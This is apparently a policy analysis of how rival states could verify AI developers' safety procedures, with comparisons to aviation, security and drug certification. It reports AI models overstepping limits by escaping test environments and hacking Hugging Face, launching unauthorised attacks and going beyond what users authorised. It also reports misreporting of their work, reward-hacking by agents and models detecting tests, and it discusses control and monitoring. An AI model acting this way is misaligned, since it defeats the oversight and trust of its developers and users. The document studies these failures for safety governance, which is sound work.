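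Tests of GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, have given conflicting results. OpenAI called it its most aligned model so far, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's tests it respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the model noticed tests so often that its low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way, according to the newsletter Transformer. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. Whether GPT-6 Astra counted as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement could therefore depend on whether the agreement named OpenAI's tests or the Institute's.

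### Automated researchers against ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design safety training. The agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery of users and reward hacking. For each one, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing methods and trying them on a model with between 2 and 7 billion weights. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

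(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A method that raised a score from 60 to 90 out of 100 therefore got 0.75. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together, and the type of average used gave zero if any benchmark failed to improve.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so a clause based on a single test may lead to improvements only on that test.

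The agents' methods also outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had made proposals. The conditions were uneven, because each researcher had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

Researchers excluded 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others had built training data to imitate the benchmark. A state that let AI agents design its safety training would need to check for both.

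This is good evidence that safety training can reduce a failure once somebody has built reliable tests for it, but much weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research is hard to check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then be confident in a misaligned model.

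### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in exposed a gap in all three clauses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model used only inside the company was mainly responsible. OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, by contrast, the company had unknowingly left a connection open.

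The hypothetical agreement covers only released models, so OpenAI could have complied with every clause. The models were also running with reduced safeguards, which makes the incident poor evidence about how well finished safety training works.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach, and that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A signed record of the earlier tests would have preserved the evidence, but would not have made anyone act on it. There is little outside evidence about those earlier months because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events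 of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds, according to its *Path to Astra*. The company also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it internally. An agreement could adopt the same rule by requiring testing before a model's first internal use instead of before its release.

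### A release that tests stopped

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on those points. Mint reports that OpenAI faced a trade-off, because a model that persists with difficult tasks may also be more likely to act without permission.

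This is the clearest public case of alignment tests stopping a leading model. The decision was costly, which makes it stronger evidence than a policy document. The case shows that tests can find faults a model displays during testing. Outsiders can't tell how many faults the same tests miss, or whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have done serious harm.

OpenAI also decided for itself what counted as passing, and a rival state would want that standard in writing before the tests began. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after withholding the earlier version. In its own report, which Zvi quotes, OpenAI says the new model scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its accounts of its work and showed more signs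 of noticing when it was being tested. This comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how far OpenAI had fixed the faults in 6.1.

### Anthropic's Bumpers

Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a procedure for aligning early human-level AI, built on the expectation that the first attempt will fail. The developer trains a model and examines it with many different methods, including behavioural tests and studies of its inner workings. If any of them reveals a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier version and trains again. The developer continues to monitor the model after release.

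The central hypothesis is that the warning signs will probably stop after a reasonably small number of training attempts, and that a model showing none is then very likely to be aligned. The essay says, "We are not certain of this hypothesis." One reason for doubt is that retraining until a model passes can select one that passes the checks without being aligned. A developer with excellent checks might retrain thousands of times without harm, but a handful of repetitions could be too many with only two or three weak checks.

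The strength of the evidence depends a lot on whether the checks fail independently. If six checks each miss 30 per cent of misaligned models, and the misses are independent, only about 0.07 per cent of misaligned models (0.3^6) will pass all six. But if 10 per cent of misaligned models recognise every kind of test and behave well in all of them, at least 10 per cent will get through, and a seventh check of the same sort won't catch them. The essay therefore proposes examining models' inner workings as well as their behaviour.

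The Hugging Face incident gives the proposal some support, because there were warning signs to find. It also shows that the loop fails if nobody acts on them. An inspector could check that a developer investigated each warning and retrained the model, but could not check whether the hypothesis is true.

### Ranking the three clauses

| Clause | Against misuse | For the model's own aims |
|---|---|---|
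| Data filtering | Strongest: controlled experiments, though on small models and one subject | Weakest: traits can pass through clean-looking data |
| Safety training | Second: refusals improve, but fine-tuning can remove them | Second: known failures become rarer in tests |
| Testing | Third: it finds weaknesses, but somebody else has to fix them | Strongest: it has stopped a release, though a pass proves little |

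The evidence for reducing misuse is strongest for data filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in their training data and then attacked them. Many experiments also support safety training, but its protection is easier to remove once someone has the model's weights. That weakness matters less while the model stays on the developer's servers, and safety training has the advantage of covering requests on any subject.

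When the concern is a model's own aims, the evidence for testing is stronger than the evidence for safety training, but only because a failed test is informative. If a model deceives its testers, the developer has a good reason to withhold it, even without knowing why it did so. The evidence for safety training comes from the same tests but depends mostly on models passing them, and a model may pass because it recognised the test.

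## What happened in other industries that certify the process?

Certifying the process has worked reasonably well in some industries, but they had advantages that AI lacks. Drug makers have to show that a manufacturing process works before they sell the drugs it produces. Aviation authorities never fully established how their software rules prevent failures, but they investigate accidents and have revised the rules several times. In computer security, evaluators certified products largely by reading documents, and the certified products were no harder to attack than others.

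### Aviation software

Nobody can test an airliner's software in every situation it might encounter, so regulators also look at how its developers wrote and checked it. They rely on industry guidelines called DO-178, first published in 1982. The current edition, DO-178C, dates from 2011.

The amount of work depends on how much harm a failure could do. A separate safety assessment puts each program at one of five levels, and the guidelines set more objectives for the higher ones. For example, developers have to be able to trace requirements to the code and tests that deal with them. For some objectives, people outside the development team have to do the checking. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, gives these numbers:

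| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

A catastrophic failure is one that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Regulators want each possible failure of this kind to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains where the figure comes from. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each has 10 systems with 10 possible catastrophic failures apiece, and none of these should ever happen, the rate for each has to be below about

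1 / (10^7 × 10 × 10) = 10^−9 per hour

For level B the target is 10^−7. Rushby points out that the targets are failure rates, but the objectives are about whether the code correctly does what its requirements specify. So it isn't obvious why meeting two more objectives should make a failure a hundred times rarer.

His answer is to treat a careful process as evidence that the program may have no dangerous flaws at all:

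P(failure) ≤ P(flawed) × P(failure if flawed)

A good process lowers the first probability on the right, and testing the finished system provides evidence that the second is low. Rushby guesses from reported incidents that recent aircraft software fails about once in 10 million hours, or more often. He also thinks it plausible that the extensive testing of complete aircraft shows that the second probability is below 1 in 1,000. The process might then assure only that the first is below about 1 in 10,000. He admits that the calculation takes shortcuts, but it suggests that people can credit a certified process with safety that comes partly from testing the product.

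### Do the objectives prevent failures?

The most direct evidence is a comparison of software certified at levels A and B. According to *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), an expert committee report from the US National Research Council, there was no discernible difference between the two levels in the number of remaining defects, many of which were serious and related to safety.

The main extra requirement at level A was a demanding form of testing. For example, if an alarm should sound when the altitude is low and the landing gear is up, the tests have to show that each condition can change the result by itself. In a survey that the Council cites, 59 per cent of respondents said this testing rarely revealed errors, and 12 per cent said it never did. Three-quarters found the cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive. The comparison casts doubt on the most expensive step, but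 it doesn't show that DO-178 is useless, since it included no uncertified software.

The accident record looks better, though not as good as it did when Rushby wrote. At that time, investigators had not blamed any crash in passenger service on a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software, working as its designers had specified, acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

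This fits a pattern Rushby had already described. Incident reports traced essentially all flight software failures to bad requirements and none to programming errors. DO-178 is meant to ensure the code meets its requirements, so a developer can satisfy every objective and still build the wrong software. A safety-training clause has the same weakness if its behavioural specification leaves out something important.

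Rushby also gives reasons for the good record that have little to do with the text of the guidelines. Investigators study every accident and incident, and their findings shape later rules. New generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart, so even a slow committee can keep up. Most of the few companies that build aircraft systems have long experience. He concludes that the approach seems to work rather well, but that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why".

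Aviation certified first and learned from failures afterwards. AI developers could investigate failures in the same way, but leading models change within months, and a model that deceives its testers may not cause a visible accident until much later.

### Writing down the missing argument

Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For level D, it runs roughly as follows:

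1. The software's requirements are a satisfactory version of what the whole system needs.
2. The finished code satisfies those requirements.
3. The software is therefore acceptably safe, provided that the system's own requirements and the separate safety assessment were right.

Holloway and Graydon found no stated reason for some of the objectives in either the guidelines or the supporting documents. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but there was little agreement about why, and even less about the reasons for assigning objectives to particular levels.

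DO-178 lets a developer substitute a new method for an old one if it serves the same intent, but the intent is usually unwritten. Rushby shows that the expensive level A testing could serve three purposes: exercising the code thoroughly, forcing developers to write very detailed requirements, and exposing code that no requirement explains. A substitute that achieved only the first would look equivalent but lose the other two benefits. An AI agreement should therefore record the purpose of every step, particularly if it lets developers use their own filters.

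Since then, the FAA has explored an optional route that would require a developer to argue that its product has a few "overarching properties". NCC Group's *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)* (2024) describes a method and software for building explicit arguments of this kind.

An explicit argument can still be a bad one. Rushby mentions that after a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless. The National Research Council recommends that reviewing a safety case cost at most a tenth as much as constructing it. That would also be a sensible limit for foreign inspectors with little time on site.

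### Certificates that did not mean better security

The Common Criteria are an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Evaluators award one of seven levels, and most commercial products stop at the fourth. According to the National Research Council, the vendor typically hired a contractor to study the product and write the required documents. Evaluators, often from another department of the contractor's company, then read the documents and reviewed the tests. The vendor could often leave troublesome features out of the evaluated version.

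Evaluators could therefore approve a product without understanding it deeply. They also focused on security features, such as passwords and access controls, while attackers looked for mistakes anywhere in the code. The Council compares this to judging a building's security by examining the door locks.

Microsoft spent many millions of dollars getting Windows 2000 certified at the fourth level, but attackers kept finding weaknesses in it. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft added practical steps during development, such as working out likely attacks and scanning the code with automated tools. This version had about half as many critical weaknesses, even before evaluators had certified it. The comparison is informal, since the two products differed in other ways and a member of the Council's committee had taken part in the work at Microsoft. But the Council found the same pattern in other products.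 For example, a database product with several certificates had more weaknesses than a competitor with none.

Nobody had shown beforehand that this scheme's process led to secure products. Good data on outcomes existed, because researchers publish the weaknesses they find. The scheme's operators knew about the problems and discussed them at length, but the Council saw no significant change of direction in the next version. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if inspectors kept confirming that the documents were in order while evidence of unsafe models accumulated elsewhere. To avoid this, the agreement could require the technical body to review the procedure whenever a certified model caused a serious incident.

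### Drug manufacturing

Drug regulators also certify processes because testing the product isn't enough. *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If 1 per cent of the tablets were defective, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including one. If only 200 of the 2 million were defective, the chance would be about 1 per cent. Testing also destroys the tablets, so the manufacturer can't test them all.

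The rules on current good manufacturing practice for drugs cover areas such as raw materials, clean and well-maintained equipment, staff training and the investigation of errors. Like a risk-management rule, they let each company choose its own methods, but "current" means that the methods must be up to date. This flexibility is less dangerous than it would be for AI, because every drug has a specification for properties such as identity, strength and purity, which laboratories can measure however the company made the drug.

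A manufacturer also has to show that its process works. The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) defines validation as collecting and evaluating data that establish "scientific evidence that a process is capable of consistently delivering quality product". It has three stages:

1. The manufacturer designs the process, using what it learned during development and while increasing production to a commercial scale.
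2. It tests whether the equipment and process can reproduce the result under commercial conditions.
3. During routine production, it keeps collecting data to check that the process remains under control.

The company should have a high degree of assurance before it sells a single batch. Validation therefore comes before certification, and monitoring continues afterwards.

The FDA's earlier approach was weaker. Yang's *Process Validation* explains that companies used to qualify by making three consecutive batches that met the standard, which left the chance of success for future batches unknown. Three good batches rule out only failure rates above about 63 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, by the calculation used earlier for repeated training runs. Under the 2011 guidance, manufacturers should instead understand what causes variation between batches and control it. AI developers can't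 yet control the variation between training runs in this way.

The third stage matters because later changes can undo earlier work. In an FDA study cited by the National Research Council, faulty software caused 242 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. In 192 of them, developers had introduced the defect during maintenance. An agreement that checked only the first release of an AI model would miss defects introduced later.

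American law also treats a breach of process as a violation in itself. If a company doesn't follow good manufacturing practice, its drugs are legally "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with them. The FDA doesn't need direct evidence of a defect to ask a court to seize them. Yet it usually advises patients to keep taking the medicine, because the risk from stopping may be greater. States could likewise treat a missed training step as a breach without claiming that it made the model dangerous.

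The FDA knows what the process is supposed to produce. Trials in patients provide evidence that a drug with a certain composition is safe and effective, and validation then shows that the factory can keep making that drug. An AI developer has no such specification for alignment.

### Accepting another country's laboratory data

The closest precedent for an international agreement is a system for sharing safety data on chemicals. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, set it up in 1981 and opened it to non-members in 1997. A company that has tested a pesticide in Germany can use the results to seek approval in Japan. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* estimates that avoiding duplicate tests saves about €309 million a year.

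Countries in the system have to accept a foreign study if it meets three conditions, according to the OECD:

1. The laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice.
2. A national monitoring programme had inspected the laboratory.
3. The OECD had successfully evaluated that monitoring programme.

The test guidelines describe how to carry out each kind of test. Good laboratory practice covers how the laboratory works, including how it calibrates equipment, cares for animals and archives results. National inspectors visit laboratories and audit individual studies. When a country wants to join, three foreign experts examine its national programme on site. A country that receives test results from abroad doesn't have to send its own inspectors to every laboratory, because it relies on the laboratory's national authority, whose work other countries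 have checked.

According to the OECD, a non-member joining the system must accept other countries' data while it builds its own monitoring programme, but the others don't have to accept its data until that programme passes. Withholding acceptance is a practical sanction because no international court has to impose it.

An AI agreement could copy this structure. An American and a Chinese authority would each inspect their own country's developers. A joint team would then evaluate both authorities, watch some of their inspections and audit a few training runs itself. If an authority failed this evaluation, the other state would stop accepting its certificates.

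The system works without validating each laboratory's results because its two sets of rules serve different purposes. Good laboratory practice helps to show that scientists carried out a study properly and recorded it honestly. The test guidelines address whether the test provides useful information about danger, and the OECD publishes validation reports to support some of them. A country that accepts the data doesn't have to approve the chemical. In AI, the tools for attesting a run correspond to good laboratory practice, but there are no validated guidelines for testing alignment.

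Two other advantages of the OECD system would be hard to reproduce for AI. First, a chemical is the same substance in every laboratory, so a country that doubts a study can have someone repeat it. An AI test on fixed weights could also be repeated, but a leading model's pretraining hardly could be. Second, the OECD system relies on national inspectors to be honest about laboratories in their own country, and a government usually has little to gain from protecting one pesticide maker's false data. It might gain a great deal from hiding a military AI project. Rival states would therefore need the jointly guarded machines and rechecks described earlier, as well as evaluations of each other's inspectors.

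The two states also couldn't simply join the existing arrangement, because it was built for chemicals and China is neither an OECD member nor one of the seven non-members that participate fully (Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand). But its rules on scope would be worth borrowing. If a country's monitoring programme covers pesticides but not cosmetics, the other countries have to accept only its pesticide data. An AI agreement could similarly begin with each state accepting the other's attested test results, and add data filtering and safety training only when each state's inspectors had shown that they could check them.

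## Is it worth verifying a procedure that nobody can show works?

Verification is worthwhile for steps with some evidence that they work, provided that governments don't respond by allowing much wider use of the model. A certificate is the verifier's confirmation that a developer followed the agreed procedure, so it can't reduce risk by more than the procedure does. If the procedure has no effect, even a perfect certificate offers no protection, and it does harm if it persuades people to trust the model more.

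### The objection

Suppose the two states in the invented agreement solve every technical problem, so that the hashes match, every replay gives the recorded result, and the released weights are the tested ones. The verifier then knows that the developer filtered the data, carried out the safety training and ran the tests. It still doesn't know whether the model will deceive its users, because nobody has shown that those steps prevent deception.

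Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors with the right technology could verify that a developer follows an approved safety case. But they add that somebody still has to make the safety cases good enough that following them leaves little risk.

The objection is strongest for safety training meant to give a model good aims. It is weaker for filtering dangerous biology out of training data, which has worked in experiments on small models. Most agreed procedures would probably fall in between, with a real but small or uncertain benefit.

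### What is a certificate worth?

The verifier's estimate of the risk from a model is

estimated risk = r − b · e

Here r is the risk if the developer skips the procedure, e is the percentage-point reduction in risk from following it, and b is the verifier's confidence that the developer followed it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20 per cent chance of causing serious harm if its developer skips the procedure and a 16 per cent chance if the developer follows it, so e is 4 points. Without attestation, the verifier thinks the developer is equally likely to have skipped or followed the procedure, and estimates the risk at 20 − 0.5 × 4, or 18 per cent. Attestation raises the verifier's confidence that the developer followed the procedure to 95 per cent, which lowers the estimate by 1.8 points to 20 − 0.95 × 4, or 16.2 per cent, so most of the risk remains.

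Wider use of the model can cancel that gain. If expected harm grows in proportion to deployment, the break-even increase in deployment is 18 / 16.2 − 1, or about 11 per cent. The table gives the break-even increase for other procedures.

| Risk if the developer follows the procedure | Estimate without attestation | Estimate with attestation | Extra deployment that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
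| 10% | 15% | 10.5% | 43% |
| 16% | 18% | 16.2% | 11% |
| 18% | 19% | 18.1% | 5% |
| 20% (no effect) | 20% | 20% | There is no gain to cancel |
| 22% (the procedure backfires) | 21% | 21.9% | There is no gain to cancel |

The case in the last row is a real possibility, since some safety training has taught models to hide a defect better. The assumption about deployment fits misuse by customers better than a model escaping from its developer's computers, because a single escaped copy might do the damage. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of wider use.

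Attestation lowers the average risk only if it changes how people act, because a change in the verifier's estimate does not by itself make anything safer. Suppose that half of all developers follow the procedure and half skip it, and that a perfect check reveals which is which. The estimate falls to 16 per cent for the first half and rises to 20 per cent for the second, so the average is still 18 per cent. But developers may start following the procedure because they expect the verifier to catch them if they don't, or governments may restrict models that have no certificate. If attestation raised the share of developers who follow the procedure from 50 to 95 per cent, the average risk would fall to 16.2 per cent.

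### Knowing that a rival is paying the same price

Safety steps take time and computing power, so a developer that follows them may worry about rivals that skip them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. A rival without such monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing power.

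Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that the company increasingly makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They cite OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models, which they say put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

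Proof that rivals are taking similar precautions could relieve some of this pressure. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that developers who can see their peers following a norm will feel less need to break it to get ahead. They suggest that such checks could start informally and later grow into a treaty.

This argument doesn't depend on whether the steps work. A rival that skips a slow and expensive step gains time even if the step is useless. That makes reciprocity the best reason to verify an unproven procedure, but it also means two states could carefully verify that they are both following a useless one.

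Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show when two states would keep an agreement. A state has no incentive to cheat if

W · (1 − d) · v < 1

Keeping the agreement has a value of 1, and winning an AI race has a value of W on the same scale. The chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe is d, and the chance that the first state to cheat wins the race is v. If W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, a state gains by cheating only when v is above about 74 per cent. They think it plausible that hardware checks could expose cheating quickly enough to keep v below that.

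Their model assumes that states avoid catastrophe if they keep the agreement, but nobody can guarantee this when the procedure is unproven. If c is the chance of catastrophe while both states comply, the right-hand side becomes 1 − c. In the results below, W stays at 1.5 and d is the invented 20 per cent.

| Effect of the agreed procedure | c | Cheating pays if the cheater's chance of winning is above |
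|---|---|---|
| Removes all the risk | 0% | 83% |
| Cuts the risk to 16 per cent | 16% | 70% |
| None | 20% | 67% |

An agreement on a useless procedure would be almost as stable as one on a weak procedure, so years of compliance would be no evidence that the procedure works. The model somewhat overstates how stable agreements would be, because it treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this and warn that, even with checks in known data centres, a race could continue in secret elsewhere.

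### Learning from failures

When a certified model causes harm, a good record lets investigators tell whether the procedure was inadequate or the developer failed to follow it. If the record proves that the developer completed every step, the procedure was not good enough. Without that proof, people who support the procedure can always blame the developer for skipping steps.

Records could also make warnings more believable. Aarne and Petrie consider a developer that catches a model making a sophisticated attempt to game its training or its tests. The developer may want other states to know, but a rival state could suspect that the warning is a trick to make it too cautious. A verifiable record of the incident would be harder to dismiss. The write-once storage that OpenAI recommends for transcripts could also make incident investigations more reliable, according to The Indian Express.

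Researchers would learn much less from counting incidents. Suppose they compared models whose developers had followed the procedure with models whose developers had skipped it, and the true incident rates were 16 and 20 per cent. They would need about 1,440 models in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If only half of the developers in the first group had really followed the procedure, that group's rate would be 18 per cent, and the researchers would need about 6,000 models in each group. Attestation makes the comparison easier, but there are far fewer than 1,440 leading models.

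A large effect would show up sooner. About 20 models in each group would be enough to distinguish a rate of 10 per cent from one of 50 per cent. For smaller effects, researchers would have to rely on controlled experiments with small models and close study of individual failures, as aviation investigators do.

### Building the machinery early

Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the sealed guarantee processor for AI chips, write that simply determining whether a developer used reinforcement learning "may not be very useful". They hope research will show how safety depends on a model's architecture and training methods, which would make this kind of check more valuable. The same reasoning applies to any other step whose effect on safety nobody understands.

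They still want work on the hardware to begin soon, because the hardware could take several years to develop and governments may need it at short notice. They also point to benefits that don't depend on a validated procedure, such as better protection against the theft of model weights. A few prototype chips would be enough for two states to practise testing each other's models.

Scher and Thiergart agree that work on some tools, including this hardware and data centres that both sides trust, needs to start early. But they warn that tools designed for today's threats may fail against an attacker with highly capable AI. The most serious cyber operations that security planners now consider involve the equivalent of about 1,000 people. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a future operation might have 100,000 AI systems that each match or exceed a human expert. Hardware is especially vulnerable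 because it takes so long to replace.

The case for building early is therefore strongest for equipment that has other uses and engineers can update. It supports developing the equipment and practising with it, which two states can do on small models without using the results to decide what anyone may release.

### When a certificate becomes permission

Officials may read too much into a certificate. Suppose a government allows the release of any model with an estimated risk below 10 per cent. A careful official would read the certificate, put the risk at 16.2 per cent and refuse the release. An official who assumes that "certified" means "safe" might put it at 5 per cent and approve it. Buyers could make the same mistake with the computer security certificates described earlier.

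The certificate would be more useful if it named the clauses, the weights and the date, and included the best available estimate of how much each step reduces risk, even if that estimate is "unknown". This would probably help specialists more than politicians or the public, who may learn only that the model passed.

Developers also use safety evidence to decide how fast to move. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI writes that its new requirements slow the release of models but "give us greater confidence to safely move forward". This is reasonable if the added confidence matches the reduction in risk. In the invented example, expected harm falls from 18 to 16.2, so deployment could grow by only 11 per cent before harm returned to its original level. If a government allowed twice as many people to use the model because it had a certificate, expected harm would rise to 32.4,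 which is 80 per cent more than the original 18.

However, this objection is weak if the developer would have released the model just as widely without the certificate. If the certificate changes only whether the developer follows the procedure, it brings the full 1.8-point gain. Deployment should therefore be decided separately, with its own limit on acceptable risk.

### Frozen recipes, research and secrets

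An agreed procedure can also hold back better ones, because a developer with a better method may have to choose between a long approval process and the old method. The revisable annexes described earlier would reduce this problem.

Another option is to regulate effort and leave the method open. Aarne and Petrie suggest a rule requiring each party to use a certain amount of computation to supervise every model it deploys. A developer could satisfy the rule with a useless supervisor, but would have less reason to do so because it would not save computation.

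Attestation may also compete with safety research for money and engineers. In the invented example, improving the procedure so that it cut the risk to 12.4 per cent instead of 16 would be worth as much as attestation. With 50 per cent confidence that the developer followed the better procedure, the verifier would estimate the risk at 20 − 0.5 × 7.6, or 16.2 per cent. With both research and attestation, the estimate would be about 12.8 per cent. When a procedure has almost no effect, research should come first, because the benefit of attestation is proportional to the procedure's effect.

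Security controls can slow research. In August, many of OpenAI's jobs were on hold until staff had moved them to more secure systems. Help Net Security reports that the company prioritized moving its safety and alignment work. An agreement could cause similar delays if it required developers to rebuild their systems for inspectors.

Inspections can also reveal secrets. Petrie and colleagues warn that current approaches to mutual verification would require extensive openness, which could speed up the transfer of technology between rivals and intensify the race. A leaked training method harms its owner just as much whether or not the safety procedure works, so a weak procedure justifies little disclosure. If only a few trusted chips are available, Aarne and Petrie suggest using them to test finished models instead of verifying whole training runs. They think this would still build much of the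 confidence that verifying whole runs would.

### Safety cases: the procedure as one premise

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Proof that a developer followed a procedure would support one premise of that explanation. People who favour safety cases don't expect a record of the procedure to prove that a model is safe.

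Scher and Thiergart summarise four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues identified in 2024. The table shows what attestation could contribute to each and what would remain unproved.

| Argument | What attestation could support | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe | The developer ran the agreed filter and tests | The tests brought out everything the model can do |
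| Control: safeguards would stop the model | The safeguards were switched on | They would stop this particular model |
| Trustworthiness: the model will behave well although it could do great harm | The developer carried out the safety training | The training gave the model good aims |
| Deference: trustworthy AI advisers judge the model safe | The named advisers saw the agreed evidence | The advisers deserve that trust |

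Attestation would still matter because a developer might depart from an approved case. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the case covers using a model only for AI research, but the developer might be tempted to have it run a pharmaceutical company, which could be very profitable.

In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Zvi was unsure that OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if the company fully implemented it. An attested record could help outsiders check whether the company had done so.

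Control arguments seem the best place for two states to start, because the states can test many of the safeguards directly. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on isolating its models. It now believes that developers should train leading models with no live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out. An agreement could add isolation to its procedure, and inspectors could attempt similar break-outs. They have no comparable test for whether safety training gave a model good aims. A failed break-out wouldn't prove that the isolation is perfect, but it would be evidence that the isolation is in place and works.

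### Limits instead of procedures

Another option is to restrict AI development until researchers know what makes a model safe. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous development only after an international body has approved a safety case. They consider safety too poorly understood to base their analysis on such approvals, so they use a limit on pretraining computation as a proxy.

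A limit doesn't depend on an untested procedure. In the invented example, cutting deployment by 10 per cent would reduce expected harm from 18 to 16.2, the same improvement as attestation. If the procedure had no effect, the cut would still reduce expected harm from 20 to 18, while attestation would not reduce it. However, a limit on computation blocks safe large models and permits dangerous small ones, and needs regular revision as training becomes more efficient.

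OpenAI now favours another kind of limit, on how far AI may surpass people. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They propose a limit that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. On this view, even a validated alignment procedure wouldn't justify unlimited development.

These limits would have their own verification problems. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own models' progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. It adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories.

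Under the proposal, developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, which again raises the question of procedures. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Pachocki had already called for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements each threshold should require. Limits can give researchers more time, but states would still need a way to decide when to raise the limits.

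### Conditions for a worthwhile certificate

The states should first ask for some evidence that the procedure reduces risk. How much evidence they need depends on how people will respond to the certificate. If they expect it to increase deployment by 5 per cent whatever they do, the procedure in the example has to cut the risk by at least 2 points, a tenth of the original 20 per cent, to break even. Filtering out dangerous biology has the strongest case for passing this test. Where the evidence is weaker, the developer could still keep records for investigators without receiving a certificate.

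Certificates also need expiry dates. Suppose attackers learn to get around the procedure, so that its effect halves every six months. After a year, it cuts the risk by only 1 percentage point. The risk from a certified model is then about 19 per cent, but the certificate was based on an estimate of 16.2 per cent.

If either state can block renewal, it could use the threat of expiry to demand concessions. Aarne and Petrie raise this problem for chips that stop working when the parties fail to agree on new rules. They suggest letting some of the parties extend the old rules, or limiting the chips to certain uses until the parties agree. For an agreement on procedures, an expired certificate could block new releases while existing services continued under closer monitoring.

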